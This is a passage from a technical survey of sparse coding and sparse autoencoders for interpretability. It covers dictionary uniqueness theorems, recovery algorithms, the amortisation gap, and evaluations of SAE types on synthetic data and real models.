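Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to small patches of natural images. The learned directions resembled Gabor functions, which are short, localised stripes at particular orientations. Neurons in the visual cortex called simple cells respond to similar patterns. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that different algorithms trained on different image collections find much the same patterns. This agreement suggests that the data determine the patterns, and explaining it was a main motivation for the paper's uniqueness theorems.

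A variant of the experiment is closer to superposition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, describe sparse coding on 16 × 16 image patches after a random matrix had halved their dimension. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating each learned feature's values with the original patches recovered the Gabor patterns. A direction in a compressed space may not look like anything recognizable, so one has to go back to the inputs to see what it represents.

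Word embeddings were an early case in which the vectors themselves came from training. An embedding assigns each word one vector, however many meanings the word has. In 2018, four years before "Toy Models of Superposition", Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that an ambiguous word's vector is a combination of directions they called discourse atoms. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose most important atoms are close to words about clothing and words about competition records. The proposal is now mainly of historical interest. It also differs from the usual setting because a word's vector combines the senses the word can have in different sentences, whereas an activation vector adds up the features active on one input.

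### When only one dictionary fits

No amount of data can determine the order of the features, or the sign and length of each direction, because changing any of these and adjusting the feature values to match gives the same data. The directions are therefore called unique if they are determined up to order, sign and scale.

Hillar and Sommer's theorems require that no two k-sparse inputs produce the same activation vector, which means that the spark of A exceeds 2k. In one version, the data contain k + 1 inputs with randomly drawn values for every possible support of size k. With probability 1, the true dictionary is then the only one with m columns that explains all the data exactly using at most k features per input. The total is

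N = (k + 1) · C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of supports.

The proof is simplest if we allow more data, with k · C(m, k) inputs on each support S and any k of them linearly independent. A rival dictionary has only C(m, k) supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of the inputs from S must share one support S′ in the rival. Their activation vectors span the whole k-dimensional subspace of S, so S and S′ span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then gives the individual directions. For k = 2, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in the line through a₁, and the matching planes of the rival must meet in the same line.

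The theorem doesn't apply to the three features in a plane whose activation vectors filled a hexagon. With two features active, the theorem requires a spark above 4, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3.

The formula requires 40 billion inputs for 64 features with eight active, and 3 × 10⁵⁴ for a million features with ten active. Garfinkle and Hillar show that most of the supports are unnecessary. Their result requires every feature to belong to the same number of supports, and the supports containing a given feature to have no other feature in common. With 64 features in an 8 × 8 grid, the eight rows and eight columns are enough, which reduces the number of supports from 4.4 billion to 16. Only one feature is in both row 3 and column 5, so intersecting the subspaces for that row and column isolates its direction.

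The proof still requires about 31 billion inputs for each of those 16 supports, because it relies on the same pigeonhole argument. This number reflects the proof method more than the difficulty of the problem. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, the pigeonhole step almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the required data.

Their theorem also allows for noise and a wrong guess of m. If another dictionary reconstructs every input to within a small enough ε, its directions match the true ones up to an error proportional to ε. A dictionary with too many columns may lack some of the true directions. In the grid, it lacks at most one for each extra column, so a dictionary with 69 columns still contains at least 59 of the 64 directions, given correspondingly more data.

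All these conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They also describe what a successful answer must look like but don't give a way to find one.

### Square dictionaries

Learning the feature directions takes much less data when the inputs are random. Spielman and colleagues study dictionaries that have as many features as dimensions and whose feature directions are linearly independent. In their model, each feature is active independently with probability θ, and its values are distributed symmetrically around zero.

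In this case each feature has a linear readout that isolates it exactly. With 1,000 inputs and θ = 0.1, such a readout is nonzero on about 100 of them. A readout that mixes two features is nonzero whenever either is active, which happens on about 190. The readouts that are zero most often therefore give the features. Spielman and colleagues prove that a constant times d log d inputs are enough for this argument, even when a small fixed fraction of the features is active at once. When only about one feature is active per input, every method needs at least on the order of d log d inputs, because it takes that many for every feature to appear at least once.

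Searching directly for the readout with the most zeros is hard, so the algorithm instead minimises the sum of the readout's absolute values over all inputs, which is a linear program. It requires the readout to equal 1 on a chosen activation vector, or on the sum of two, to exclude the readout that is always zero. This finds the dictionary with high probability if at most about √d features are active at once and the number of inputs is at least of order d² log² d. The program fails once the number of active features reaches the order of √(d log d). At d = 4,096, ignoring constants, the guarantee covers up to 64 active features and requires about 1.2 billion inputs.

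This method depends on a kind of linear readout that superposition rules out. Suppose a million features have directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, and any 4,096 of those directions are linearly independent. A nonzero linear readout can then be perpendicular to at most 4,095 of them, so it responds to at least 995,905 features.

### Clustering inputs that share a feature

Arora and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn dictionaries with more features than dimensions if the coherence μ is low. The algorithm begins by sorting the inputs, which doesn't require any estimate of the directions.

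If two inputs have no active feature in common, the inner product of their activation vectors is a sum of about k² small overlaps with random signs, and this sum is typically no larger than kμ. If they share one feature, the sum also contains the product of that feature's two values, which is at least 1 in absolute value. When kμ is below a small constant divided by log d, the inner products for inputs that share nothing reliably fall below a cutoff of 1/2 in absolute value. Some pairs that share several features can also fall below it, because those features' contributions may cancel.

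Linked inputs don't form separate groups, because an input with k active features belongs to k groups. To tell whether three inputs share a feature, the algorithm counts the other inputs linked to all three. If they share one, every input containing that feature can be counted, which is a fraction of about k/m. If they share none, a fourth input can still be linked to each of them through a different feature. There are about k³ ways to choose one active feature from each of the three inputs, and the fourth input contains all three chosen features with probability about (k/m)³. The resulting fraction, about k⁶/m³, stays below k/m as long as k is below m^(2/5).

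The estimate (k/m)³ holds if three features are active together at most a constant factor more often than they would be if they were independent. But a group of features that regularly appear together could produce many false links.

The activation vectors of inputs that contain feature i vary most along a_i, so the algorithm collects those inputs and uses their direction of greatest variance as an estimate of a_i. It then refines all the estimates with a form of alternation, whose error shrinks rapidly because it starts close to the truth.

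In the basic version, the number of active features can be up to a constant times the smaller of 1/(μ log d) and m^(2/5). Apart from the logarithm, the first limit matches what coherence guarantees for basis pursuit with a known dictionary. The number of inputs needed to reach accuracy ε is of order

(m²/k² + mk²) log m + m log m · log(1/ε)

For a million features with ten active, the first part comes to about 10¹¹. This is far below 3 × 10⁵⁴, but the guarantee may not apply to a layer of realistic width. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11, so 1/(μ ln d) is about 1. If the unspecified constant were 1, the guarantee would cover only one active feature.

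The theorem also assumes that active values average to zero, are independent given the support, and have magnitudes between 1 and some constant. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues break the first assumption because their feature values are never negative. A second theorem by Arora and colleagues drops the zero-average assumption and allows much more co-occurrence, but it requires that no more than roughly d^(1/4) features be active, which is 8 at this width. The √d barrier is a limit of these particular methods, since Arora and colleagues also mention a later algorithm that handles a number of active features almost proportional to d, although its running time grows faster than any polynomial.

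### Features that occur together

If two features are always active together in a fixed ratio, their directions a₁ and a₂ appear in the activation vectors only in that ratio. No method can separate the two directions, but a method can reconstruct the data perfectly without separating them.

Varying the ratio helps less than one might expect. Suppose a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and both features are active on every input, with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If learned values may have either sign, any two linearly independent directions reconstruct every input exactly, so only the penalty on the sum of absolute values distinguishes between them. Turning both true directions 15° towards each other lowers the average of that sum by 13%. The sparse coding objective is therefore lower for directions 60° apart than for the true ones, which are 90° apart.

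Inputs with only one of the two features favour the true directions, because a rotated dictionary needs two values to describe them. Suppose each feature occurs alone equally often, with the same spread of values. Turning both directions by a small angle t lowers the penalty on a joint input by about t on average and raises it on a single-feature input by about t/2. The true directions are therefore a local optimum only if single-feature inputs outnumber joint ones by more than two to one. A penalty that counts nonzero values instead of adding up their sizes would favour the true directions as long as each feature sometimes occurs alone, but it is much harder to minimise.

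Some features never occur alone. Whenever "dog" is active, "animal" should be too. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an identity that shows what remains uncertain in such a case. For a parent feature p and a child feature c,

x_p a_p + x_c a_c = (x_p + λx_c) a_p + x_c (a_c − λa_p)

for any λ ≥ 0 (a free number here, unrelated to the penalty weight). Both sides use two features, which are active on exactly the same inputs as before, and no value becomes negative. The parent's direction is the same on both sides, but the child's can shift by any multiple of it. For perpendicular directions and λ = 1, the new child direction is 45° away from the old one. An observer can thus learn exactly when "dog" is active and still have the wrong direction for it.

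### Dictionary size and the number of active features

The uniqueness theorems compare dictionaries that use at most k features per input. Peng and colleagues ask what happens if an alternative dictionary has fewer features in total but may use more of them per input. They assume that h = Ax holds exactly, that feature values are never negative, that at most k features are active per input, and that A never shrinks a 2k-sparse vector by more than a fixed factor. They also assume that every combination of k features occurs, with values varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them. They call the features of such a dictionary atomic.

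Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same kind can reproduce all the activation vectors with fewer than k active features, and no other dictionary of size m can do so with k. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2k active features on some inputs. The simplest example has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, with one feature active at a time. The first two directions alone can still represent every activation vector, but inputs along the third now need two active features instead of one, which is the minimum the theorem allows.

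The assumption about combinations is the weak point because it requires inputs with every possible set of k features, including sets that no text would ever contain.

A second theorem is closer to practice. It concerns a dictionary with m′ columns, fewer than the true number, and allows reconstruction errors. The average squared error need only be within a constant factor of the best possible for that size. Exactly k features must be active on each input, their values must be reasonably spread out, and no feature may almost always bring another with it. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m′) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m′ most common. The small dictionary then approximately recovers every feature with

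p_i ≥ C · T(m′)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on either dictionary's size. Roughly speaking, a dictionary of the m′ most common features makes errors in proportion to T(m′), so one that performs nearly as well can't afford to miss a feature much more frequent than that.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem covers about √m′ features, ignoring constants, or 362 for a dictionary of 131,072. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, the rare features together outweigh almost any single common one, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing whenever many features are missing. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

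### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They learned the dictionaries by training sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a few active units, on 90 million texts. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 directions, with 32 to 128 active at a time.

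The most common features should reappear in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in each of the five larger ones. Chance can't explain this, since random directions at these widths typically have cosines within 0.02 of zero.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across datasets, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

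These results are good evidence that the learned directions are stable, but weaker evidence that they are the true feature directions. Two dictionaries can both learn a single direction that blends two features if those features occur together in both datasets, as "tree" and "sidewalk" might in the view from one window (the paper's example). Nobody can check whether the directions are correct without an independent list of the model's features.

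The third test did use known labels. Peng and colleagues looked for units that respond to categories at several levels, such as cities grouped by region, species, and the opening letters of a text. They predicted that sufficiently large dictionaries would contain units for both the broad category and its subcategories. Averaged over categories, the two largest dictionaries had the best recovery at every level. For inputs starting with "a", the table shows how often the Gemini model's best unit for that letter was active when the second letter was h, b, p or s.

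| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The broad feature almost disappears at the middle size and then returns. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of directions a family of features receives. With one direction for "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best choice is mostly "pet", which is active for both animals. With two, the better choice is to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no unit is active for all pets. With three, each feature can have its own unit.

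However, the larger dictionaries in this experiment also had more active units per input. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones as many active units as the largest, the dip disappeared. The middle-sized dictionary may therefore have lost the letter "a" because too few of its directions could be active at once, rather than because it had too few in total.

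## Sparse autoencoders as approximate sparse recovery

Peng and colleagues learned their dictionaries with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), now the usual tool for this job in language models. Instead of solving an optimisation problem for every activation vector, an SAE estimates the feature values with one fixed formula. A ReLU SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W(h − c) − t)

ĥ = Bz + c

Here z is the list of estimated feature values, B is the estimated dictionary and c is a learned offset. Each unit of the SAE has a row of W as its probe vector and an entry of t as its threshold. Training adjusts all four to minimise the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty λΣz_i. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values:

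z = ReLU(keep_k(W(h − c) − t))

### One thresholding step

For nonnegative values, iterative soft thresholding repeats the update

z ← ReLU(z + τBᵀ(h − Bz) − τλ)

Starting from z = 0, the first iteration gives ReLU(τBᵀh − τλ), which is the ReLU encoder with W = τBᵀ, every threshold equal to τλ, and no offset. The TopK encoder is likewise a first step of iterative hard thresholding. The SAE stops after this first step, so it never applies the readout to the residual.

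The example of four directions in three dimensions shows what the missing iterations do. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active with value 1, τ = 1/2 and λ = 0.1. The first iteration gives (0.45, 0.45, 0, 0.53), so the largest value belongs to feature 4, which is inactive. Further iterations lower that value to 0.05 and raise the values of features 1 and 2 to 0.87. A smaller λ brings the result closer to (1, 1, 0, 0).

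An intermediate option is to learn several steps. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun did this in 2010 with LISTA, the learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. The update above can be rearranged as

z ← ReLU(τBᵀh + (I − τBᵀB)z − τλ)

LISTA treats a fixed number of these updates as the layers of a network and learns their parameters by training. Vompa compares a ReLU SAE's encoder to LISTA without the refinement steps. In each update, the term (I − τBᵀB)z corrects for interference between features based on their current estimates. Learning the matrix I − τBᵀB freely would require m² entries, or a trillion for a million features, so the iterative SAEs described below compute the correction from B instead.

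### The amortisation gap

Amortised inference means learning one function that maps every input to its answer, instead of working out each answer separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the sparse values that the encoder returns and the best ones that an unrestricted algorithm could find. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal answer for every activation vector.

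O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. This holds even when compressed sensing guarantees that another decoder recovers every value exactly.

The proof supposes that the encoder does return every value correctly and derives a contradiction. Let M = WA, so that M_ij is the response of unit i to feature j. The rank of M is at most d. We can ignore the offset c, because it only shifts the thresholds. Now consider four inputs, with every active feature at value 1:

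- With no features active, unit i must return 0, so t_i ≥ 0.
- With only feature i active, unit i must return 1, so M_ii − t_i = 1.
- With features i and j active, unit i must still return 1, so M_ii + M_ij − t_i = 1.
- With only feature j active, unit i must return 0, so M_ij − t_i ≤ 0.

The second and third conditions give M_ij = 0 for every pair. M is therefore a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all at least 1, so its rank is m, but its rank can't exceed d, which is smaller than m. The published proof leaves out the thresholds, and O'Neill and colleagues note that the result extends to encoders with biases.

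Their illustration has three features, two dimensions and at most two active features, like the three directions at 120°. With those directions, the ReLU readout is exact for one active feature but returns half the correct values for two equally active ones. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pairs, but the readout for a single active feature would then be 2 instead of 1. The subtraction rule handles both cases because it compares the three readouts with one another, which a unit with one probe and one threshold can't do.

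The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and a nonzero gap may do little harm. In the frame with 50 features in 25 dimensions, a threshold identifies every set of three active features, but the theorem still applies because the recovered values aren't all exact. O'Neill and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that a ReLU autoencoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary finds the right support on most random inputs. Those proofs don't conflict with the theorem, which concerns exact recovery of every sparse input in a single pass.

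### How much a stronger encoder helps

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. They matched learned features to true ones and averaged the absolute correlations between their values, so a perfect score is 1. Their stronger encoder was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one extra layer.

When the encoders trained directly on the true feature values, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. When each method had the true dictionary, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising the values separately for each input did best. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%.

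Even basis pursuit with the true dictionary would fail on many inputs in this test, because the Donoho–Tanner limit for 16 features in eight dimensions is 3.08 active features. A larger test used 1,000 features in 200 dimensions with 20 active, well below the limit of about 49. The MLP's advantage over the SAE's encoder was slightly larger there, so the difficulty of the small test doesn't explain it. The comparison with sparse coding is harder to interpret because the feature values came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU encoder can't return negative values.

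O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 features from each method, based on the texts that activated each feature most. A second instance of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The median F1 score for these predictions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the SAE.

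Sparse coding with 100 inference steps also scored about 0.6, no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues think they trained the sparse coding model poorly, and they don't know why the MLP did so well. The experiment shows that a more complex encoder needn't make features harder to interpret, but it gives no evidence that iteration itself helps.

### Matching pursuit and hard thresholding as encoders

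In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace the sparse autoencoder's separate encoder matrix with matching pursuit. Their MP-SAE uses plain matching pursuit, without the least-squares step of orthogonal matching pursuit, and training updates the dictionary by backpropagating through all the selection steps.

MP-SAE was motivated by hierarchy among concepts. On synthetic data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK applies the TopK rule across a batch of inputs) turned the children's directions towards their parents'. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few units to reconstruct the input on their own, kept the levels apart but created negative overlaps between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and the sibling structure unless the overlap between siblings was high.

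On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs for the same number of active features. Its dictionaries overlapped more as a whole, but the directions it selected for any one input overlapped less. As theoretical support, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result that matching pursuit can recover the active features of a highly coherent dictionary if the large overlaps stay within small groups of directions. Running MP-SAE for extra steps at test time never increases its reconstruction error, whereas a TopK SAE can reconstruct worse if k differs from its training value.

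Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from the output of a TopK encoder and refines it by iterative hard thresholding, with a learned step size for each iteration and a ReLU after each update. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of active features, while matching pursuit needs at least one step per active feature. Vompa compared the methods on an early layer of CLIP and a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active features and four times as many directions as dimensions. The added loss in the table measures how much worse the model's predictions became when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

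| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 refinements | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 refinements | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

The last two rows require about the same computation. On CLIP, both iterative encoders clearly beat the single step. On Qwen, only matching pursuit did, and extra hard-thresholding steps increased the added loss.

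Vompa concludes that the best decoder depends on how feature values are distributed. CLIP's feature values are fairly similar in size, while Qwen has a few very large ones. For example, suppose feature 1 has value 100, feature 2 has value 1, and an inactive feature 3 overlaps with feature 1 by 0.05, with no other overlaps. The readouts are 100, 1 and 5, so a one-step TopK encoder with k = 2 selects features 1 and 3. Matching pursuit subtracts feature 1 first, which leaves only feature 2 in the residual.

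The example explains why a single step fails, but not why hard thresholding did worse than matching pursuit, because one hard-thresholding update with a step size of 1 also corrects this mistake. The evidence comes from one layer in each of two very different models, so the link to the distribution of values is plausible but not established.

### A wrong encoder or a wrong dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that SAEs fail when familiar features appear in combinations absent from training. Optimisation with the true dictionary did recover such combinations, so the failure must come from the SAE's encoder, its learned dictionary or both.

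Either the dictionary or the encoder can be wrong on its own. Suppose that every training input activates exactly two of the three features in the plane, each with value 1. An encoder with doubled weights returns the right values on all of these inputs, but on a new input with only one feature active at value 1, it returns 2. The dictionary is perfect, so the error comes from the encoder, and computing the activations by optimisation with the same dictionary would remove it.

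If two features are always active together in training, the SAE may learn one direction for their sum, which is a dictionary error. When one of the features later appears alone, no encoder can recover its value with that dictionary.

One can test whether an SAE's encoder or its dictionary is the problem by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with an optimiser. In a small experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, per-input optimisation scored highest with the true dictionary, but about the same as the SAE when it used the SAE's learned dictionary. The dictionary was therefore the main obstacle in that experiment. Vompa suggests that the encoder's limits could explain the failures on new combinations, but a better encoder added after training may not be enough.

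Errors in the encoder's values also affect the dictionary, because training fits the dictionary to those values. Sparse coding, which inferred the values by optimisation throughout training, learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one than the autoencoder did.

### Recovery when the features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a larger test on synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where 34 features are active on average. Most of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only with its parent, and some tend to occur together. The activation vectors are exact sums of feature directions plus a constant, so a nonlinear representation can't explain failures. At this size, the Donoho–Tanner curve puts the recovery limit above 100 active features for random directions.

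Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each SAE unit as a detector for the true feature closest to its direction. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

Such a probe compares one inner product with a threshold, as an SAE unit does, so the encoder's single-step form can't account for most of the difference. Training without labels is harder, and the SAEs had only 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has units. When units are scarce, an SAE can lower its training loss by mixing several features in one unit.

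MP-SAE explained the most variance on these data but did poorly at recovering the features. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, it explained even more variance but recovered the features' directions less accurately and detected the features less reliably. The other SAEs explained less variance.

Greedy selection can reduce the error with directions that have nothing to do with the input, and it does so more easily when there are fewer dimensions. Among 4,096 random directions in d dimensions, the one closest to an unrelated random vector has an overlap of about 3.8/√d with it. Subtracting that direction's contribution removes 1.9% of the vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and 5.7% in 256. The higher explained variance that Costa and colleagues found on vision models is therefore weak evidence that MP-SAE had found better features.

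In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE types on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of units. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no feature directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only three of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When feature frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

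The version with equal frequencies is a hard recovery problem, although Korznikov and colleagues call it the simplest toy setting. For nonnegative values, the Donoho–Tanner curve puts the limit at about 16 active features at this size, so basis pursuit would fail on most inputs even with the true dictionary. The TopK result is more impressive as a result, because an SAE can apparently learn the directions even where basis pursuit could not recover the values. The difficulty also means that the failures of the other three types may not carry over to easier conditions.

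### Directions that stay near their random start

Real models offer no list of true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with partly random components would score well too. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
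- A soft-frozen decoder keeps every direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.
- A frozen encoder keeps random probe vectors, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. For one SAE type, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. For another, its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. This score measures how accurately a language model can predict which texts activate a unit, given a written description of that unit. In the main comparison, the baselines also came close to full training on detecting a concept from a single unit (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

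The soft-frozen decoder could learn a great deal, so its directions were not fully random. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a rotation of 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The completely frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it did clearly worse on two measures. It explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained SAE. But it matched the trained SAE's 0.70 on concept detection in one setting. Concept detection depends only on when each unit is active, which the encoder could still learn.

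Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's feature directions, since many other dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well. A good interpretability score shows that a description predicts when a unit is active, but the unit may still blend several features, and its decoder direction may be wrong.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. If a new type of SAE clearly beats the random baselines, that is better evidence of learning than a high score alone. SAEs can also be useful without recovering the true dictionary. Shi and colleagues conclude from their survey that recovered features help detect concepts and intervene on models in particular settings. One can test these uses directly, for example by checking a detector against labelled texts.

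One argument for the single-step encoder is that a more powerful method might extract features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues trace this concern to 2023 work on SAEs by Bricken and colleagues. Like the encoder, a neuron in the next layer takes one inner product with the activation vector and applies a nonlinearity. If an optimiser can recover a feature but no such neuron can, the feature may play no part in the network's next computation.

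O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because a transformer's activations come from many rounds of attention and nonlinear processing. Vompa adds, citing a separate proof, that transformers can implement algorithms like LISTA across their layers, so a network could in principle use features that no single step can read. The proof doesn't show that trained language models do this.

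## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

The recovery guarantees assume that each activation vector is an exact sum h = Ax, that few features are active at once, and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. The typical-case versions also assume that the active features are independent of one another or of the dictionary. A trained network can violate any of these assumptions. Some violations make a guarantee inapplicable, some only lower the number of features it covers, and others disappear once we describe the activations with a slightly different model.

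Researchers can measure activation vectors directly, but they have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This makes many tests of the assumptions circular, because an SAE describes any activations as a sparse sum of fixed directions, whether or not the network works that way. A result is more informative when it goes against what SAE training favours, as when some units stay active on half of all tokens despite a penalty on activity.

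### The direction that activations share

Activation vectors in transformers tend to point in similar directions even when the inputs are unrelated, which is called anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures this in two standard ways. The first is the average cosine between randomly paired vectors. The second is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the vectors' average length. Both are near 0 when the vectors are evenly spread and 1 when they all point the same way. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine is about the square of the mean-norm ratio.

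The measured cosines between activations are high. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average of 0.75 between text activations and 0.74 between image activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both. Even between text and image activations, the average was 0.65. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a mean-norm ratio of 0.950 for 169 activation vectors representing different demographic groups in a language model. That corresponds to an average cosine of 0.90, though the similarity of the prompts probably accounts for some of it. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine in Llama models rises sharply at the second layer and then falls.

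Similar activations don't require similar feature directions. Suppose that h = c + Ax, where the offset c is the same for every input and perpendicular to all the feature directions. If two inputs have no overlapping features, the cosine between their activation vectors is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖Ax‖²)

This equals 0.75 when the offset's squared length is three times that of the rest. Subtracting c restores h = Ax exactly, so a shared offset changes the model without weakening any guarantee. SAEs already include a learned offset for this purpose.

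In practice, people usually subtract the average activation vector, which also removes the features' average contribution. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, this raised the overall correlation between the model's activations and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three kinds of demographic group tested, so the average evidently contained some useful information.

Activations can also be unevenly spread even after we subtract their average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the contributions one layer of a Llama model makes to its activations cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033. That is about twice the 0.016 expected of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and matches what random directions would give in about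 940.

This kind of unevenness weakens a constant, because the effective number of dimensions replaces d. For a million features in random directions, basis pursuit can recover about 370 active ones in 4,096 dimensions, but only about 57 in 800 and 33 in 500. The comparison is rough, since a single layer's contributions may involve far fewer than a million features.

### Overlaps between tokens and between learned features

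Tokens are convenient for checking near-orthogonality because we know what they are. Each row of a language model's final matrix, the language model head, scores one token as a candidate for the next position. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats each token as a feature and compares these rows in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia model families. With the rows rescaled to unit length, their average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, but the data were noisy and the paper doesn't fit a line to them.

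An average squared cosine near 1/d is consistent with near-orthogonality, but it can't distinguish a careful arrangement from a random one. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch lower bound on this average is 0.00128, and random directions average 0.00130. Because the average covers more than a billion pairs, it can also be this low when many pairs nearly coincide. Also, the rows are probe vectors, used to read the activation vector, and a good probe can point in a different direction from its feature.

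Liu, Liu and Gore studied toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with features of unequal frequency. When training kept the feature vectors from shrinking, the common features had vectors longer than 1. The average squared overlap among these longer vectors was close to the Welch bound, and in most cases their overlaps varied less than those of random vectors. There were about d²/2 of these longer vectors, close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame. Rarer features had shorter vectors and much larger overlaps, so the coherence of the whole dictionary is a poor guide to the overlaps among common features.

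*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE that learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions from the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, an image model. Most pairs of directions overlapped only slightly, but large overlaps were more common than among random vectors, and the directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as the directions for white shirts and black shirts.

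For a dictionary of this size, the Welch bound is 0.036 and random directions would have a coherence of about 0.22. A nearly opposite pair raises the coherence almost to 1, so the coherence guarantee for basis pursuit covers only inputs with at most one active feature. Combining each opposite pair into one feature with positive and negative values would remove that problem, but the clusters of similar directions would remain, and the guarantee would still not cover inputs that activate several directions in one cluster.

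The SAE itself may produce some of this geometry. Its units can't be negative, so it needs two opposite directions for a feature that can take either sign. Fel and colleagues also required every direction to be a weighted average of typical activation vectors, and they suggest that training places more directions where the activations vary most. We therefore can't assume that the network's own features overlap as much as the directions in this dictionary do.

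### Active features per token

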